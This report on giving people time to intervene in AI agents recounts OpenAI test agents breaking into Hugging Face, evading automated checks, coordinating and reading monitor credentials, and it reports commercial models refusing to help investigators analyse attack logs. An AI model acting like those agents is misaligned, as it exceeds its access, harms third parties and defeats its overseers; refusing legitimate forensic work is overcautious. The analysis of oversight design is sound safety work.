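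Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the attack, but the company did not give them the priority it should have or connect them while the attack was going on, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face partly blames the volume of activity, since the agents' few successful attempts were mixed in with thousands of failed ones. This differs from ordinary alarm fatigue because many of the alerts were real but each looked minor.

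It is less certain when a person understood that the alerts belonged to one attack. According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which points to detection on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which points to Monday 13 July. Perhaps the first alerts came on Saturday and people recognised the attack on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting to get serious signals to a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so the weekend probably delayed its response.

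Hugging Face cut the intruder's access on 13 July. This was the only way it could stop the intrusion, and it protected only Hugging Face's systems. The agents kept running, and by 19 July they had gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

The investigators at Hugging Face then had to find out what the intruder had touched. They wanted AI models to help them read a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models they tried first refused. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards did not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours, when it says this would usually take days. It advises other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need one. Repairing the damage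 was a much bigger job, and Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure, according to SANS's *SEC536*, a course page from a security training organisation.

### How the two companies found each other

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists both the announcement and OpenAI's contact under 16 July, but its timeline comes from a short conference talk. OpenAI's written report gives them separate dates, so 17 July is more likely for the contact.

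OpenAI did not suspect its own agents until another alert on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on its research network. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five hours and 34 minutes later. Before then, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. With a one-hour deadline to respond, OpenAI would have begun stopping the runs by 13:03 UTC, at least 100 minutes before the agents started reading the secrets.

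On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored outside the company. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already revoked two that were part of its own investigation. Hugging Face had also come across the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Each company had held part of the evidence, and one exchange was enough to connect it. If OpenAI had known on 17 July what its agents had been doing, the question it asked Hugging Face as a customer could have led to the same discovery three days sooner.

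OpenAI privately notified Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the agents broke in on 11 July and a week after Hugging Face shut them out. Reports that say OpenAI took "ten days" count from the break-in to the public statement on 21 July.

Hugging Face itself detected the attack on its systems. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which could easily be read to mean that OpenAI had spotted the attack. OpenAI clarified in its August report that the alert of 19 July concerned its own network and that nobody saw a connection at the time.

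Stopping every copy of the model took longer still. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using that family of models, but found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. Responders had no single control that could halt all such jobs. Control Room was later meant to provide one.

### OpenAI's explanations and its critics

OpenAI gives three main explanations for the late response. The early signals did not reach the right leaders. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which OpenAI already used on many training runs, were not running on these tests. The agents' behaviour did not fit the usual categories of safety incident or security incident, so the response needed several specialist teams at once. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, the company had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its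 products.

The third explanation best accounts for the decisions of June and July. The on-call staff and the July responders were handling security alerts, and a security team naturally looks for a weakness to close. An alignment researcher who saw the same message board might have worried more about what the agents would try next. OpenAI intends to specify which teams must join a response and to list behaviour that triggers escalation, such as unauthorised coordination between agents.

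OpenAI also says its present monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often described in their reasoning what they were doing. But the claim concerns behaviour that OpenAI has since studied closely, and the next failure may look different. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June people investigated an alert and let the run continue.

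The agents do not seem to have been particularly hard for a person to catch. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the incident and found that the agents put less effort into avoiding people than into evading automated checks (The Next Web, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). About 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on the board (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so anyone who had looked there would have found plenty.

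Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents. Those instructions would help outsiders judge whether the on-call staff had reason to see the activity of 27 June as part of the test. Dubach, writing before the August report, observed that nobody had disclosed what conditions would have led someone to stop the test. The August report describes new conditions for stopping but not the ones in force at the time.

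The independent review doesn't fill these gaps. Redwood Research says it concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and that OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies were outside its scope. The reviewers took no payment from OpenAI and read about 1,300 agent transcripts, so their account of the agents' behaviour is credible. But the decisions of late May, 27 June and 5 July came before that period, and the only public account of them is OpenAI's. OpenAI concedes some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing the practices behind these decisions.

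Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a law requiring companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. The EU's AI Act already requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But The Next Web points out that this duty begins when a model goes on the market, and the internal model that did most of the damage was never released. The duty might still partly apply, since agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

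Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The security expert Bruce Schneier asks why the authorities are not charging the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. A prosecution might reveal who knew what in June, but it could also make employees at other companies less willing to write down their suspicions.

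### What a one-hour response would have changed

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, in figures quoted by Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. That is a span of 107.8 hours, so the average rate was

*17,600 ÷ 107.8 ≈ 163 actions an hour*

If each stage of OpenAI's later safeguards took its full time (30 minutes for the alert, 30 minutes for the investigation and 35 seconds for Control Room's stop), the agents could still take about 165 actions. That is under 1% of the total, but far too many for anyone to review one by one as they happen.

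The average covers days with very different rates. Hugging Face counted 1,135 actions on 10 July, when the agents were mostly exploring, and 7,677 on 11 July, when they broke in. In the same hour, the agents would have taken about 48 actions on the first day and 323 on the second. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack, and a future incident with more agents working at once could produce far more actions in an hour, even if each agent worked no faster.

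Most of the agents' actions failed, so the number of actions is a poor measure of harm. What the agents had achieved by a given time is a better one. They first extracted data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July and first ran their own commands there at 16:07, eleven and a half hours later. If someone had stopped them within an hour of the first extraction, Hugging Face would have had to replace leaked credentials, but probably not rebuild a third of its infrastructure.

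But the hour begins only when a monitor raises a concern. At the average rate, each day before that would have added about 3,900 actions, almost 24 times as many as could occur during the response. In July, OpenAI's alert came more than ten days after the first recovered action, when the attack on Hugging Face was already over. If the present monitoring would indeed have paged someone a day before the break-in, a team that used its full hour would have had 23 hours to spare. For harm that unfolds at this pace, shortening the delay before the alert matters far more than shortening the 35 seconds.

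It is less certain that the new rules would have stopped the run on 27 June. That day's alert was accurate, since agents were scanning the network. Applied strictly, the rules would have halted the run eleven days before agents regained internet access on 8 July. But on-call staff could have judged the scanning normal for a hacking test and recorded a false alarm. Even a pause might have stopped only that run, while agents in other runs kept using the message board.

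### The September pause

OpenAI's procedures were tested in practice in September 2026, when a research model in training contacted an external chatbot. A second model monitoring it flagged the contact, according to The Insider, but the run continued until someone stopped it by hand.

Detection time had fallen from days in July to minutes in September, but response time had fallen less. Responders took about two and a half hours from the alert to stop the model, compared with more than five and a half on 19 July. An agent collective working at July's average rate would have taken about 440 actions between the September model's first contact and the stop. The September model did much less harm than that number suggests, since OpenAI reported only limited access, but the responders could not have known this in advance.

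After stopping the run, OpenAI also paused training of its most powerful models, its second pause in three months. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. In July, OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about and restarted the tests two days after opening an incident, but the agents found another route within about a day. Cutting off internet access doesn't require anyone to foresee the next route, but it makes some research harder because certain tasks need live web pages. OpenAI had allowed limited access before July for that reason.

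## Ways to give people more time to intervene

Cutting a model off from the internet gives people more time to intervene, because anything it does wrong stays on the company's computers while they work out what happened. Other measures lengthen the intervention window by slowing the harm or making it reversible, or shorten one of the four periods that make up an intervention. All of these measures have drawbacks, usually lost speed or extra staff time.

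### The five-second pause of May 2010

Many exchanges pause trading automatically when prices move too fast. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then largely recovered, an event traders call the flash crash. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated it together and published their findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

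Much of the trouble was in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One fund manager's program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In those 13 minutes, investors reducing their positions sold about 80,000 contracts and investors building theirs bought only about 50,000, which left about 30,000 for short-term traders to absorb.

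At 2:45:28, the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers came back and the price began to recover. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause let participants enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but slides published by the SEC (2010) also show the rebound starting at the pause.

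The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, so the pause did not remove the cause, but it gave everyone else a moment to reconsider. Five seconds is long enough for a person to cancel an order but too short to find out why a market is falling, and trading firms' programs may have used the time better than people did. It is unclear how much the pause helped, because nobody can rerun the afternoon without it. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds could be too short after a big news event.

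The exchange's software reacted only to the state of the market, so it needed no information about the fund manager's program. Its simple rule gave others time to decide what to do. This approach suits unanticipated outputs because the rule can take effect before anyone understands the problem.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that kill switches will work well for AI agents, because someone has to specify in advance which events trigger them. Trading pauses partly avoid this problem because they are triggered by the size of a disturbance, whatever its cause. But that works only for harm that shows up in a quantity somebody measures. The false murder tip in Philadelphia was a single short web form, so no limit on volume would have caught it.

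### A thousand pauses in one morning

By 2015, US exchanges had a rule that set a price band for individual securities around their average price over the previous five minutes. If a security couldn't keep trading within its band, trading in it paused for five minutes. On 24 August 2015, after a sell-off that began with fears about China's economy, the rule caused 1,278 pauses, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*.

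Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like shares. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate of more than 1,000 pauses in these funds. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, counted 302 funds that paused, out of 1,569. On these figures, each affected fund paused more than three times on average, so many must have reopened and soon paused again.

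The pauses also slowed the funds' recovery. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying the fund when it is cheap and selling those shares. They can't do this while the fund is paused, and when some of the shares are paused they can't be sure what the fund is worth. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings that morning.

The exchanges later amended the rules so that a pause lasts until the security's main exchange has reopened trading, instead of expiring on its own (Federal Register, 2017). NYSE also wanted longer halts, to give buyers and sellers time to come back into balance.

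Companies that pause AI agents could face the same difficulty. Suppose a shared service fails and a monitor pauses 200 sessions that depend on it. An operator who needs five minutes to check each session has almost 17 hours of work. If the sessions resume on a timer instead, they will probably run into the same fault. The operator needs to be able to see that the pauses have one cause and resume all the sessions together once somebody has fixed the fault.

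### Limits on scope, speed and spending

A speed limit gives people more time to intervene without stopping the work. The agent that followed the Windows junctions deleted about 55,550 files in 100 seconds. At ten deletions a second, it would have needed more than an hour and a half. If the developer had checked after ten minutes, he would have found about 5,200 live files gone instead of 48,218, assuming the live files were evenly mixed with the others. The deletion he wanted, of about 7,300 files, would have taken 12 minutes instead of 13 seconds, a small delay for work that nobody is waiting for.

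Limiting an agent's scope reduces the harm it can do before anyone notices. An agent that can write only to one folder cannot delete a home directory if the operating system enforces the limit and follows junctions to their real destination. The limit slows the work whenever the agent needs something outside its folder.

A spending limit needs the same enforcement. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but nothing stopped the router when the position exceeded that limit. The limit must also apply to the right amount. A $50 cap on any single gift would have stopped Anthropic's vending-machine agent from giving away a PlayStation, but the earlier agent lost money on metal cubes through many small sales. Catching those losses would have required a cap on their total.

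Delayed execution holds an action back and then carries it out unless somebody cancels it. An email program could show the user each message an agent writes and wait 15 minutes before sending it. This takes less effort than an approval gate, but the action goes ahead if nobody responds. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip after 72 days, so even a month's delay would have run out before anyone looked.

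Making actions reversible by default can give people weeks instead of seconds to intervene. A delete command can move files to a trash folder that the agent isn't allowed to empty, and an agent can save a message as a draft instead of sending it. Google Cloud has suggested grouping an agent's actions into chunks that a user can undo as one unit. Gardhouse and colleagues object that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist after an agent has acted on the outside world. Keeping everything can also be a problem, because a company may have to erase a customer's data permanently on request.

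A company can also limit how many people a new model reaches. If OpenAI had given its flattering GPT-4o update to one user in 20 until the company recognised the fault, the other 95% would never have received it. But a small group can miss a fault too, and the users in OpenAI's trial had liked that version.

### Choosing which actions have to wait

Applying every limit to every action would make an agent nearly useless. Partnership on AI counts handling financial data, altering critical code and creating legal liability as high stakes, and summarising text as low stakes. It also notes that some actions through other companies' services are only conditionally reversible, as with a hotel booking that a guest can cancel until Friday. A company could combine stakes and reversibility like this:

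| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Summarising a report: let the agent work and review the result | Sending a meeting invitation: hold it for a few minutes |
| High stakes | Changing critical code in a test copy: set limits and check before the change goes live | Transferring money or permanently deleting records: wait for a person |

Singapore's government framework for agents adds two reasons to ask a person: unusual behaviour and boundaries the user has set. Asking about unusual behaviour could catch an unforeseen action that the table puts in the wrong cell, but it would also cause false alarms.

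An agent can also present its plan before it starts and flag the irreversible steps. The user then does much of the understanding and deciding before anything runs. Users of Claude Code seem to read such plans, but a plan contains only what the agent expects to happen. In the case of the junctions, the plan would probably have listed "clean up the test folder" with no step flagged as irreversible.

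### Agents that ask when a person would step in

Claude Code already stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. An agent could do this better if it could predict when its user would want to step in. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University tried to build such a predictor in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*.

In one study, 20 people each completed 20 tasks on websites with the help of an agent. Ten of each person's tasks were set, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and the other ten were their own. Participants could pause the agent, take some steps themselves and hand back control. The set tasks had an average of 8.7 steps, of which participants took 1.6.

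People stepped in to correct mistakes, to enforce preferences they hadn't fully spelled out, and to get past obstacles such as complicated menus. Some stopped the agent before it could make a mistake they might not be able to undo. Some rarely intervened, some alternated with the agent throughout, some made brief corrections and handed back control, and some stepped in late and finished the job themselves.

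The researchers then trained AI models on these sessions to decide, before each step, whether to ask the user or continue. They left out the people who never intervened. The test covered 251 steps, and people had intervened at 37 of them. The published scores imply the following counts:

| Who decides when to ask | Interventions predicted, out of 37 | Needless requests |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that never asks | 0 | 0 |
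| An agent that always asks | 37 | 214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training | 16 | 59 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, without special training | 12 | 55 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on the sessions | 8 | 8 |

The trained model was right at 85.3% of steps, as often as an agent that never asks. It missed 29 of the 37 interventions, more than the untrained Gemini did. But half of its requests came at the right step, compared with about a fifth for Gemini and Claude. Guo and colleagues prefer a timing score from 0 to 1 that also penalises early requests according to how far ahead of the real intervention they came. On this score the trained model and Claude were almost the same, at 0.303 and 0.293. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

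The researchers then put a trained predictor into the agent and had 16 people use it. Their ratings averaged 36.8% better than the earlier agent's on questions such as whether they felt in control and whether the agent matched their preferences. Only four of the 16 had used the earlier agent, and the study didn't randomly assign people to a version. It also measured satisfaction, so it can't show whether the predictor prevented any harm.

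A predictor like this would probably help least with outputs that nobody planned for. It learns when people did step in, which isn't always when they should have. If users tend to miss a certain kind of failure, the model will learn to continue when it happens. If someone never intervenes, it would learn never to ask them, even though they may be the person who most needs to be asked.

### Six levels of intervention

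When an agent hands over to a person, that person needs options besides accepting its work or shutting it down. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) proposes six levels of intervention, ordered by how much planning they require.

| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the system for a while | Stops a self-parking car until a group of children has passed |
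| 2 | Takes over, or changes one decision | Drives through a construction site |
| 3 | Changes a rule or threshold for now | Lowers the car's speed on a scenic road |
| 4 | Changes something to see what happens | Raises an alarm threshold to test whether the alarm was needed |
| 5 | Changes how the system will act for a future period | Reduces garden watering for several days |
| 6 | Adjusts several connected processes | Delays several household appliances until the sun is back |

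An operator with only seconds to respond can manage level 1 and perhaps a rehearsed version of level 2. The higher levels require an understanding of the system that people rarely have when an output surprises them. A designer could therefore make the pause immediately accessible and leave the other controls for afterwards. Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan actions and did not test them on users.

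In Herrmann's scheme, an intervention is always temporary, and the system resumes by itself or with one simple action. Some truck drivers, for example, switch off an emergency-braking assistant when cars cut in ahead of them and then forget to switch it back on. A button that suspends the assistant for a set time would solve this. People may also be more willing to pause a system, and so decide faster, if restarting it is easy.

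Automatic resumption is riskier when nobody knows what went wrong. The braking assistant works properly and is only briefly unwanted, but an agent that has started deleting the wrong files may continue when the timer runs out, so it should stay paused until a person clears it to resume. Herrmann also recommends recording interventions, because a system that people keep correcting in the same way needs a permanent change.

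### Preparing the person

Mitchell and colleagues propose keeping overseers alert and competent by rotating them between tasks, enforcing breaks and splitting long or high-stakes jobs into shifts. These measures mainly shorten the time people take to notice a problem, but they are expensive. Mackworth's observers began to miss more signals after about half an hour. If two people alternate at that interval, the organisation needs twice the staff unless each has other useful work in between.

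Training and regular practice without AI should shorten the time people need to understand a problem. Drills in stopping the system should shorten the time they need to decide and act, as they do for reactor operators. Because a drill rehearses a failure that somebody has thought of, drills are probably most useful for steps that every emergency shares, such as finding the right control and knowing whom to call.

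Deliberate friction adds time before a person approves a risky action. The program might display a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" or offer several options instead of one to accept. Another version makes people record their own judgement first, which did not help the physicians working with a failing AI. Friction makes sense only when the system is waiting, because a reflective question would delay someone trying to stop an agent that is emptying an inbox.

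Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring the overseers. If someone's review times fall while their approval rate stays the same, they may have stopped reading. The researchers acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a manager could use the data to judge employees. Reviewers who are being timed can also learn to wait 30 seconds before clicking "approve".

Mitchell and colleagues drew these proposals largely from research on other kinds of automation, and they call for experiments with agents. They present no trial showing that rotation, drills or reflective questions help people who oversee AI agents. The predictor from Carnegie Mellon has been tested with such people, but the trial was small and measured usefulness. Trading pauses have long been used in real markets, but the participants were not supervising an AI agent. Rotation and breaks still seem a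 reasonable bet, since tiredness hardly depends on what a person is watching. The case for friction is weaker, because people can learn to click through a question as they click through a permission prompt. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their overreliance.

### Whether the delays defeat the purpose

People use agents because they work fast and without supervision, so pauses and narrow limits can remove the reason for using one. Gardhouse and colleagues say that oversight in general can be costly and undermine an agent's core value. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each waits ten minutes for a person, the waits add up to almost seven days, and a company with that rule would soon drop it or stop using the agent.

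The usual reply is to delay only irreversible actions. If only about eight of the 1,000 actions are irreversible, as Anthropic's sample suggests, the total wait falls to 80 minutes. The agent can often do other work while it waits, and it can leave the irreversible step until last so that one decision covers the whole job.

This works well for programming, where most steps happen in a copy that the user can restore. It works less well for an agent whose job consists of irreversible actions. If a customer-service agent sends 300 replies a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all would take a person ten hours a day. The company could instead let the agent answer routine questions without review, cap the refunds it can promise, and have a person handle messages that contain legal threats or medical complaints. Some bad replies would still go out before anyone read them.
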